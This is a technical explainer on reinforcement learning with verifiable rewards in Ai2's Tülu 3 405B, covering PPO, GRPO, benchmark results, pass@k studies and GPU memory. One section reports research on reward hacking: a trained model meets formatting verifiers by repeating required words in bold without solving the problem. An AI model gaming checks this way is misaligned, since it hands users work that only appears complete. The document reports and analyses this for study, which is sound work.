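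PPO needs a second network, the value model, which is often about as large as the policy. It predicts the reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. Suppose it predicts 6 for the rice question, because the policy solves such problems about 60% of the time. A correct answer then has an advantage of 10 − 6 = +4, and a wrong one has −6. On an easier question with a prediction of 9.5, a correct answer would get only +0.5. The advantage determines how much PPO raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens, so an expected success changes the policy very little.

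The value model also helps locate mistakes. If its prediction drops from 6 to 1 just after the policy writes "300 ÷ 3", PPO can assign much of the blame to those tokens, even though the verifier scores only the finished answer. The KL penalty also applies token by token.

Writing answers is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and large further changes become risky. PPO therefore limits, or clips, the benefit from changing a token's probability:

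$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

$A$ is the token's advantage, and $\rho$ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, and a token had a probability of 0.30 when it was generated. The objective stops increasing once the token's probability rises above 0.36 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.24 if its advantage is negative.

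Clipping restrains how much the model changes from a single batch. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, so the objective also needs the KL penalty.

### How GRPO does without a value model

A value model as large as the policy takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* to avoid it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the value model's prediction:

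$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. If six of eight answers to the rice question are correct, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65, so a rare correct answer has much more weight. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the verifier's rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

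The size of the reward cancels out of this formula, so the advantages would be the same if a correct answer received 1 instead of 10. The size matters in PPO, because the KL penalty is subtracted from the same reward.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps one fewer set of weights in memory than PPO but usually needs far more answers per prompt. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per prompt. If the reward comes only at the end, GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't single out "300 ÷ 3" as the mistake.

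DeepSeek used GRPO to raise a 7B model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%, using rewards from trained reward models, so the choice of algorithm is independent of the choice of verifier. Ai2 kept PPO for Tülu 3 405B and used a value model of only 8B parameters to save memory. Researchers have since often combined GRPO with verifiers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this combination with a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL penalty.

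### What Ai2 learned from the 8B model

Ai2 tested the main design choices on its 8B model, where a run took little enough compute to repeat. One choice was how to initialise the value model, and starting from a general reward model worked best. That makes sense, since a reward model can already score a text, and a value model must do much the same for an unfinished one.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's reward. This made the results noisier, and the verifier's reward alone worked better. On a word problem with a known solution, judging style adds little to knowing that the answer is right, and it can reward a well-presented wrong answer.

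Ai2 also compared starting RLVR from the SFT model with starting it from the DPO model. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point to get there. This distance matters because when Ai2 varied $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.01, lower values weakened the penalty and let the policy drift further, and models that drifted further usually had a lower average score across all the benchmarks.

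The objective helps explain this. As with DPO, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{v/\beta}$. For a correct answer, $v/\beta$ is 10/0.05 = 200, and $e^{200}$ is so large that the ideal policy would drop all wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their old proportions. If the reference solves a problem half the time, each correct answer becomes twice as likely, and the KL is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Even for a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts, the KL is 4.6. In principle, then, the policy can reach perfect accuracy without moving far from the reference on problems that the reference sometimes solves. Real training is much less precise, because an update that makes one correct answer more likely also changes the wording of others and the answers to unrelated prompts. Much of a large drift therefore consists of changes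 that weren't needed to earn the reward.

*Tülu 3* gives two values of $\beta$ for the 70B model, 0.07 in its list of settings and 0.7 in the text. The lower value is probably correct, because it falls within the range that Ai2 tried at 8B.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brought modest gains to the 8B Tülu 3 model. GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4, while MMLU fell from 68.7 to 68.2, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Ai2. DPO had already raised IFEval by more than eight points, so most of Tülu's skill at checkable instructions came from earlier training.

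### Learning the checker instead of the skill

A verifier checks one narrow property of an answer, so a policy can learn to produce that property without doing the rest of the task. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. In an appendix, Lambert and colleagues show it happening with the formatting constraints. Training with $\beta = 0.01$ produced answers that satisfied the constraint at the expense of the request, while the comparison run at $\beta = 0.1$ avoided this problem.

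Pyatkin and colleagues give a more extreme example from their own training. The prompt was a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response also had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, four given keywords and the word "interview" at least five times. The model repeated the required words in bold and did not try to solve the problem. The verifiers for these constraints could not distinguish this from a real answer.

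It is harder to tell whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general or only the kinds its verifiers check. IFEval can't settle this for Tülu because Ai2 trained on all 25 of IFEval's constraint types, and Tülu's low scores on IFEval-OOD had already given reason to doubt that it had learned the general skill. IFBench, the follow-up to IFEval-OOD, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The final Tülu 3 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

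Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's short list of constraints. They are probably right, but the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores exaggerates the overfitting, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Counting statements and questions while writing is harder than avoiding capital letters, even for a model that has trained on neither. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong commercial models in mid-2025, also scored below 50% on IFBench.

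Another of their experiments separates the two explanations better. They trained a model on IFEval's types of constraint but changed the numbers, for example by setting a limit between 20 and 40 sentences in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the test's range. Because the constraint types were the same, part of what the models learned must have been tied to particular values. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

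More variety helped with unfamiliar constraints too. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 additional training constraints, none of them in IFBench, and combined several in each prompt. They trained the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B on these and on IFEval's constraints, using GRPO:

| Tülu 3 8B version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
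| Final Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| After the new constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The score rose 19 points on constraints absent from training, which is good evidence that RLVR can teach a skill that carries over, at least to related tasks. The new training constraints require the same basic abilities as IFBench, such as counting and copying. Ai2's original run had raised the score by only 3.4 points, not much more than the sampling error of a test with 300 prompts.

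Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other tests as slight, but the new training lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests, by 12 points, more than half of what DPO had added. In a separate check, the constraint was hidden from GPT-4.1, which rated how well the answers dealt with the rest of the request. It rated the answers from before the new training higher.

To repair this, they brought back the reward model that Ai2 had rejected in its earlier experiment. An answer that satisfied the verifier got an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. The resulting model recovered to 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 86.1 on IFEval. But it reached only 30 on IFBench, losing about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The run also used fewer answers per prompt, which may account for some of the loss.

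The two findings about reward models are compatible. A correct number is most of what anyone wants from a word problem, so adding a reward model's score mainly adds noise. When a prompt asks for an answer in lower case, a response may meet that requirement and still be useless, so the reward model's score helps by measuring the quality that the lower-case check misses.

A verifier can also sort existing answers into preference pairs for DPO, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on the same prompts, starting from Tülu's DPO model. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO 79.7. On IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a gap too small to favor either method. The DPO pairs came from other models, whereas GRPO trained on the policy's own answers, so the IFEval gap could come from the algorithm, the on-policy data, or both.

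### What Ai2 meant by "novel"

*Tülu 3* introduces RLVR as a new method, but its related work section names several precursors. STaR, from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning and trained it on the attempts that led to the known answer. VinePPO, a 2024 variant of PPO, used right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K and MATH, which Ai2 also used. Other researchers had rewarded models for writing programs that passed tests. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of such methods.

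The objective was hardly new either, since only the source of the reward differs from the older one. The claim of novelty does hold for how Ai2 used it. Earlier work had mostly applied checkable rewards to a single field, usually mathematics or code. Ai2 extended them to formatting instructions, trained on these and mathematics together, and made this training the last stage in building a general assistant. It also published the experiments on value models, starting points and drift that another group would need to do the same. Ai2 also coined the name, which researchers still used in 2026.

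## What the reinforcement learning run at 405B showed

Ai2 had verifiers for school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and formatting constraints, but its reinforcement learning run at 405B used only the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. Lambert and colleagues left out GSM8K because SFT and DPO had already brought the model close to the maximum score on that test, and the formatting constraints because training on them had helped little in early runs.

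Ai2 suggested that larger models are better suited to complex tasks requiring specialised data. A narrower explanation, saturation, is enough for the GSM8K result. PPO learns little from problems that the policy nearly always solves, and after DPO the model already scored 94.2% on the GSM8K test, against 59.9% on MATH. Saturation explains the result for formatting constraints less well, because the model scored 85.0 on IFEval and still had room to improve.

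### Seventy-five steps

In each step, the policy generated 1,856 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the verifier scored them, and PPO updated the weights once. Ai2 ran 75 steps, which produced 139,200 answers, or 18 to 19 attempts at each problem. The settings list a total of 300,000 answers, or about 162 steps, so the run stopped less than halfway through. Ai2 had meant to continue but ran out of computing capacity.

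MATH accuracy rose from 59.9% to 67.3%, and more than five points of that gain came in the first 25 steps, a third of the run. Lambert and colleagues saw no sign that accuracy had levelled off by the end, and they think more training might have raised it further. The learning rate was probably still a little over half its initial value at that point, since it followed a linear schedule.

The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The gain of 7.4 points is far too large to come from a lucky choice of questions. Ai2 published only one training run, and a second might have produced a different gain.

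The other benchmarks changed much less. The average over nine tests rose by 1.0 point, and MATH alone accounts for four fifths of that. GSM8K rose by 1.3 points although the model no longer trained on it, plausibly because training on harder mathematics carried over. IFEval rose by 1.0 point, which is within its sampling error, and the two programming tests each fell by about a point.

Lambert and colleagues give two accounts of which checkpoint they released. They write in their infrastructure section that, for every model size, they took one from before the end of the run. They write beside the plot of the 405B run that they released the last checkpoint saved. Both statements can be true if training continued for a few steps after the last save.

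The difference affects comparisons between sizes. At 8B, Ai2 tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that scored best on MATH and IFEval, so luck may have raised the 8B model's scores. If Ai2 took the last available checkpoint at 405B, the larger model had no such advantage.

### Gains at three sizes

In its launch post, Ai2 reported that RLVR had improved MATH performance "more significantly at a larger scale", meaning at 405B compared with 70B and 8B. These are the MATH scores behind that claim:

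| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 31.5 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| After DPO | 42.0 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| After RLVR | 43.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| Change during DPO | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 |
| Change during RLVR | +1.7 | +0.7 | +7.4 |
| Change over both stages | +12.2 | +9.3 | +3.9 |

RLVR brought by far the largest gain at 405B, but the 70B model gained less than the 8B model, so the gains did not rise steadily with size. Over DPO and RLVR together, the 405B model gained least. It also had the fewest errors left to correct after SFT, but that doesn't explain its smaller gain, because the two stages removed only 11% of the SFT model's errors at 405B, compared with 18% at 8B and 20% at 70B.

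The 59.9 after DPO is the oddest number in the table. The same stage had raised the smaller models' scores by eight points or more, yet it left the 405B model behind the 70B one. Lambert and colleagues do not explain the drop in their account of the 405B run, but they do say that cost limited how many settings they could try at this size, so DPO may have been badly tuned. One pass over preference pairs probably changed how the model wrote its solutions rather than erasing much mathematical knowledge, and reinforcement learning could have undone some of that change quickly. This would fit the rapid gain in the first 25 steps, which took the model past its SFT score.

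The 7.4-point gain over the DPO model is a fair measure of this stage, since without RLVR Ai2 would have released a model that scored 59.9. But nearly half of that gain only recovered points lost during DPO, so the 3.9-point gain over SFT is a better guide to how much the last two stages improved the model's mathematics.

The starting points were not the only difference between the three runs:

| Setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
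|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | MATH, GSM8K, constraints | MATH, GSM8K, constraints | MATH only |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Answers per batch | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.07 or 0.7 | 0.05 |

The choice of problems may matter most. MATH supplied a quarter of the prompts at 8B, and Ai2's settings allowed for 100,000 answers in total. The 8B model therefore generated at most about 25,000 answers to MATH problems, less than a fifth of the number the 405B model generated. That much extra training on MATH problems may well produce a larger improvement on them, whatever the model's size.

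The 70B run is an especially poor comparison because the policy hardly moved, with KL staying well below 1 throughout. Lambert and colleagues suspect the low learning rate, and report that KL could explode at a higher one. The 405B run used the same low rate and drifted much further, so the rate can't be the whole explanation. A stronger KL penalty may also have limited the 70B policy if β was 0.7, the less likely of the two published values. Whatever the cause, a gain of 0.7 points from a policy that barely changed is weak evidence of what RLVR can do at 70B.

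Ai2 also presented each MATH training problem with solved examples in the style of the test prompt, and the verifier used the test's rules for finding the final answer. The policy could therefore earn rewards by getting better at this format as well as by solving more problems.

DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points but raised its score on DeepMind Mathematics, a test Ai2 had held out during development, by only 0.7. At 70B, DPO raised the MATH score by 8.6 points, while the DeepMind Mathematics score fell by 0.3. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent during development. They attribute much of the gap to LaTeX, the notation used for MATH answers. Their models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, which does not call for it, and this often disrupted the reasoning and prevented the grading program from finding the answer.

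The smaller gains from RLVR transferred better. At 8B, RLVR added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Mathematics, and at 70B it added 0.7 and 0.4. These results are mildly encouraging for the 405B model, but Ai2 published no DeepMind Mathematics score for it, so it is unclear how much of its 7.4-point gain would carry over.

The run showed that RLVR can work on a model of this size, and that 75 steps can raise its MATH score by much more than sampling error. It is not good evidence that RLVR helped more because the model was larger, since the data, the settings and the effect of DPO also changed. Training the 8B and 70B models on MATH alone, with matched settings and several repeats, would test this fairly and take much less compute than another run at 405B.

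### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

Ai2 said its result was similar to the findings of DeepSeek, which had published its R1 reasoning model earlier the same month. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from a base model of 671 billion parameters, without SFT first. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems that year, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

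DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 32B base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, lists AIME 2024 scores of 47.0 for this model and 71.0 for R1-Zero, an earlier figure than the 77.9. The larger model scored higher, but these are final scores, whereas Ai2's claim is about gains. The two base models also differed in pre-training data and design.

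Other results in the survey also varied widely with the recipe. Several groups applied reinforcement learning to the same 32B Qwen base and scored between 48.1 and 60.4. Xiaomi's 7B MiMo reached 56.4 through reinforcement learning on its own base model, well above DeepSeek's 32B reinforcement learning result. The 32B Qwen base did even better with imitation, scoring 72.6 after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on examples generated with R1, about the same as R1-Zero.

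Larger models might benefit more from this kind of training because they usually guess better. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that the rewards only help if the base model is already a decent guesser. If the correct answer is among its 15 most probable ones, training can move it to first place. Larger models should therefore earn rewards on more problems, though a small model with good pre-training can also guess well enough to benefit.

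DeepSeek's run was also much larger than Ai2's. It lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers, 38 times as many as Tülu 3 405B generated. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per answer and later doubled the limit, while Ai2 allowed 1,024. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

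Tülu could not have improved in that way, because an answer that ran past 1,024 tokens without finishing lost 10 points of reward. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its KL penalty no longer tied the policy to its starting point. Ai2's comparison holds only loosely, in that both groups improved a very large model's mathematics by rewarding correct answers.

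### Whether such training extends what a model can solve

The MATH score measures how often a model's single answer is correct. A higher score could mean that the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

To distinguish these possibilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once is:

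$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model still solves only the first, so it scores 50%. Training has made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

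Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they mainly tested models that another project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and the MATH training set, rewarding only correct answers. These started from Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

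They also trained a model themselves on a different set of mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its score with 256 attempts fell as training went on. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and saw only small differences, which suggests that Ai2's choice of PPO was not decisive.

A model given hundreds of attempts can guess a number correctly without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved at all. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had written at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, it had done so for five out of six problems, after they set aside one ambiguous case. The check is small, but lucky guesses do not seem to explain most of the effect. Results were similar on programming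 tests, where guessing is very unlikely to work.

By contrast, a 7B Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base model at both small and large values of $k$, so distillation seems to have taught it new methods. Tülu's SFT data contained many solutions written by GPT-4o. If the same holds at 405B, Tülu probably learned any new mathematical methods from those solutions, with RLVR making its use of them more reliable.

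This study is the most relevant of the later research to Tülu 3 405B because it included a Llama 3.1 model and its training problems included the same MATH set. However, its largest model had 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Tülu's size. Its mathematics experiments also started reinforcement learning from base models, whereas Tülu had already gone through SFT and DPO. The programming experiments started from fine-tuned models and gave similar results, so the earlier stages alone may not remove the effect.

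When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, accuracy with one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below that of the run without the penalty. The result is surprising, because the penalty keeps the policy near a model with more varied answers, and it comes from a single setting. Still, it gives no reason to assume that Ai2's KL penalty preserved Tülu's range.

Tülu is also unlikely to have learned to solve many problems far beyond its reach, because it made only 18 or 19 attempts at each problem during the 405B run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempt gives training no successful reasoning to reinforce. If Tülu solved a problem once in 20 attempts on average, it had about a 61% chance of ever earning the reward for it. For a problem that it solved once in a hundred attempts,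 the chance was 17%. Practice on other problems could have raised these odds somewhat, but the model mostly earned rewards on problems that it could already solve fairly often.

This limit may not apply to reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues also see their finding as a weakness of current methods, and suggest that larger training runs and better exploration might help. Ai2 used no curriculum and had enough compute for only a short run.

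Ai2's released scores contain one small hint that RLVR narrowed Tülu's range. The 405B model's HumanEval score, measured as pass@10, fell from 97.2 to 95.9 during RLVR. That is a loss of about two of the test's 164 problems, far too few to show that the range had narrowed. Ai2 published the weights from before and after RLVR, so a direct test would need no further training. Sampling 128 answers per problem from each version on 500 MATH problems would take 128,000 answers, slightly fewer than the training run produced.

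### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models have improved even when trained with rewards that did not favor correct answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the Qwen2.5-Math models made significant gains on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test, and on AIME even when the rewards were random. Rewards for the format alone and rewards for wrong answers also worked. In the same experiments, Llama models often did not gain from such rewards.

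The effect of random rewards is surprising, because they should raise and lower the probability of good answers equally often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect to PPO's clipping. It reports that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads probability over possible tokens. If entropy falls, the policy gives its most likely answers more often, which can raise the score of a model whose most likely answers are usually right. A policy can also settle on poor answers this way, so the paper does not treat lower entropy as a replacement for real rewards.

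Clipping probably mattered less in the 405B run than in many others, because Ai2 made only one update per batch at this size.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that what a model has trained on matters as well as its family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. One came from the end of the main pre-training phase, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next phase, called mid-training. Both learned from exactly the same stored answers, with the same random rewards. These were the average gains in percentage points:

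| Source of the stored answers | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The answers and rewards were identical within each row, so the difference must come from the weights. About 0.1% more training had made the model much more responsive to rewards that contained no information. The quality of the answers also mattered, since both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's answers.

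This makes Llama's different behavior less reassuring about Tülu. By the time RLVR began, Ai2 had already trained the model on a great deal of mathematics and then on preference pairs, so it was no longer an ordinary Llama base model. Some of its rapid early gain could have come from a general change in how it answered, which might have depended little on whether the rewards were correct. A run with random rewards would have measured this directly, but Ai2's published RLVR experiments don't include one. The evidence from Llama makes it likely that correct rewards produced most of the gain, but it comes from much smaller models, and OLMo shows how quickly a model's response can change.

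### Memorised answers and gains that do not last

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random or wrong rewards improve Qwen models by activating memorised answers. On this hypothesis, the models had already seen the test problems or close copies, and reinforcement learning made them recall the answers more often and reason less. Their scores would rise on those tests but not on new problems.

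Whether this applies to Tülu depends largely on Llama 3.1's pre-training data, which nobody outside Meta can inspect. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, so that data could easily include copies of them. Such copies matter less in comparisons between Tülu, Hermes and Instruct, but they could have contributed to a gain during RLVR, because the training might have made the model rely more on what it had memorized. No published result shows that this happened at 405B, and the findings on Qwen may not hold for a model with different pre-training data.

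Some reported gains from reinforcement learning have shrunk or disappeared on retesting. DeepSeek distilled a 1.5B model from R1, and other groups trained it further with reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several of the resulting models. OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on competition problems, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models improved modestly on AIME 2024, but most of that gain did not carry over to AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across the benchmarks.

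These were tiny models that had already learned long reasoning from R1, so their results are weak evidence of how much a 405B Llama model can gain. The retest is more useful as a warning about small benchmarks, since a single problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME. Ai2 measured its gain on 5,000 problems, so it is much less exposed to such noise. The failure to carry over to a newer exam is more relevant, because Ai2 reports the 405B model's gain in competition mathematics only on MATH, the test whose format it had used in training. The AIME 2025 problems appeared in February 2025, within two weeks of the model's release, and neither Meta's pre-training data nor Ai2's training prompts can have contained them. Testing the DPO and final versions on them would show whether the gain extends to new problems, although only a large gain would stand out on 30 problems.

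## The hardware, time and memory that 405B training took

Ai2 used a cluster of 256 GPUs for reinforcement learning and ran out of computing capacity after 75 steps. Training at this size needs so many GPUs because the model and the values used to update it don't fit on fewer machines.

### Fitting the model into memory

Running a model requires only its weights. Training also requires a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change it, and the records of the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the change. Nous used AdamW, an optimiser that keeps two running averages per weight. A common arrangement, assumed here because neither group gives its own, takes 16 bytes per parameter:

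| What the GPUs store | Bytes per parameter | Total at 405B (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculations | 2 | 0.81 |
| Gradients | 2 | 0.81 |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 1.62 |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 1.62 |
| Total | 16 | 6.48 |

The precise copy is there because single updates are tiny, and rounding to two bytes would erase many of them.

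Nous trained on servers, or nodes, with eight 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPUs each. Holding 6.48 terabytes takes 11 of these nodes. Teknium and colleagues found that they could train with as few as seven, which hold 4.48 terabytes, but only with CPU offloading. This keeps some of the values in a server's ordinary memory and moves them to the GPUs when needed. They estimate that offloading cut training efficiency by 45%, so the same work would take about 1.8 times as long.

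Nous used offloading because GPU memory was short, but that does not explain why six nodes were too few. The limit may have been the nodes' ordinary memory. In the offloading setup that *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes, ordinary memory holds the precise weights, the optimiser's records and four-byte gradients, which again take 16 bytes per parameter. That would be 0.93 terabytes per node on seven nodes and 1.08 on six. If Nous's servers had about one terabyte each, seven would be the minimum, but Nous did not publish the amount. The newer nodes in *FlashNext-RL* each have eight B200 GPUs with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, so five of them could hold all 6.48 terabytes without offloading.

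Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. To save memory, the software can keep only the input to each of the model's 126 layers and recalculate the rest. Each input has 16,384 numbers per token, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens still takes about 34 GB at two bytes per number. Nous used 16 nodes for its final run, so each of the 128 GPUs held 51 GB of the values in the table. The activations bring the total to 85 GB, slightly more than an H100 has. Nous must therefore have reduced this total, perhaps by storing the optimiser's records less precisely or by continuing to offload some values.

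DPO adds a reference model, which takes up another 0.81 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nous trained a LoRA adapter, which avoided storing this second model as well as gradients and optimiser state for the frozen weights. Ai2 instead calculated the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset once and saved them, so it could train without the reference model in memory. It also processed the chosen and rejected answers one after the other rather than together. Lambert and colleagues found that these two changes saved memory and left the training loss nearly identical.

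### Why more GPUs meant larger batches

Nous spread the model over its 128 GPUs with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), so each GPU stores 1/128 of the values. To calculate a layer, the GPUs send one another their pieces of it. Each GPU briefly holds the whole layer, applies it to its own sequence of text, and then discards the pieces it received. After the last layer, the GPUs combine their gradients, and each updates its own share of the weights.

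Each GPU works on a different sequence, so an update uses at least as many sequences as there are GPUs. Nous used a batch size of 128 on 128 GPUs, and 48 on 48 GPUs for the smaller models. The batch can be larger if each GPU processes several sequences before an update. In Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction*, 64 GPUs each process two examples, one at a time, before an update, for a batch of 128. With 256 GPUs the minimum is 256, and Ai2 doubled its SFT and DPO batches to that size for the 405B model because of the GPU count.

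A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates from the same data. Nous packed its examples into sequences of 8,192 tokens with 4% padding, which works out to about 1,550 updates over four passes for the 405B model. A batch of 48 would have given about 4,130 updates. The number of GPUs therefore changed the batch size, which trainers would rather choose by experiment.

Meta avoided this by having groups of GPUs work on the same text. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes splitting each matrix across 8 GPUs and the layers into 16 pipeline stages, so that 128 GPUs shared one batch of text. Meta's 16,384 GPUs formed 128 such groups, each processing 16 sequences per update, for a total of 2,048. Plain data parallelism would have needed at least 16,384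 sequences, one per GPU.

Teknium and colleagues expected that future 405B training would probably need tensor parallelism too. Nous added it for its next 405B model, Hermes 4. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* that training took 71,616 GPU-hours on 192 B200s. Hermes 4 took more GPU-hours than Hermes 3 mainly because it trained on more data, 56 billion tokens compared with 1.56 billion, counting repeats.

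### Checking the figure for Hermes 3

Nous reports 2,086 GPU-hours for the final SFT run of Hermes 3 405B, or about 16 hours on 128 GPUs. A standard estimate of the work involved is six operations per parameter per token, two to calculate the output and four to calculate the gradients. Four passes through 390 million tokens give:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (1.56 \times 10^9) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

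That works out to about 505 trillion operations per second on each GPU over 2,086 GPU-hours. NVIDIA lists the H100's theoretical peak as 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so Nous reached about 51% utilisation.

This utilization is possible but high. Meta reached 38% to 43% in pre-training, although keeping thousands of GPUs busy is harder than 128. The same estimate gives 14% for Nous's 8B model and 28% for its 70B model. The run also processed about 748,000 tokens per GPU-hour, nearly as many as Hermes 4 did on newer GPUs (782,000), though Hermes 4 used sequences twice as long.

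The high utilisation also suggests that the final run offloaded little or nothing. If offloading had still reduced the run's efficiency by 45%, utilisation without it would have been 93%, which is not believable. Nous more likely made the model fit by storing some values less precisely. The published hours might also leave out some overhead, such as restarts or saving the model.

### How Ai2 divided 256 GPUs

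Reinforcement learning involves generating answers as well as training on them, so Ai2 used 16 GPUs to generate and 240 to train. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a single node. Sixteen GPUs have 1,280 GB, which leaves room for the answers in progress. Ai2 generated the answers with vLLM, a program for generating text quickly, and used tensor parallelism to give each GPU a sixteenth of the weights.

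After every update, the training GPUs sent the new weights directly over the network to the 16 GPUs that generated answers, which would otherwise have kept using the old policy. Each transfer took about 25 seconds. Ai2 credits a fix suggested by vLLM's developers with making these direct transfers possible.

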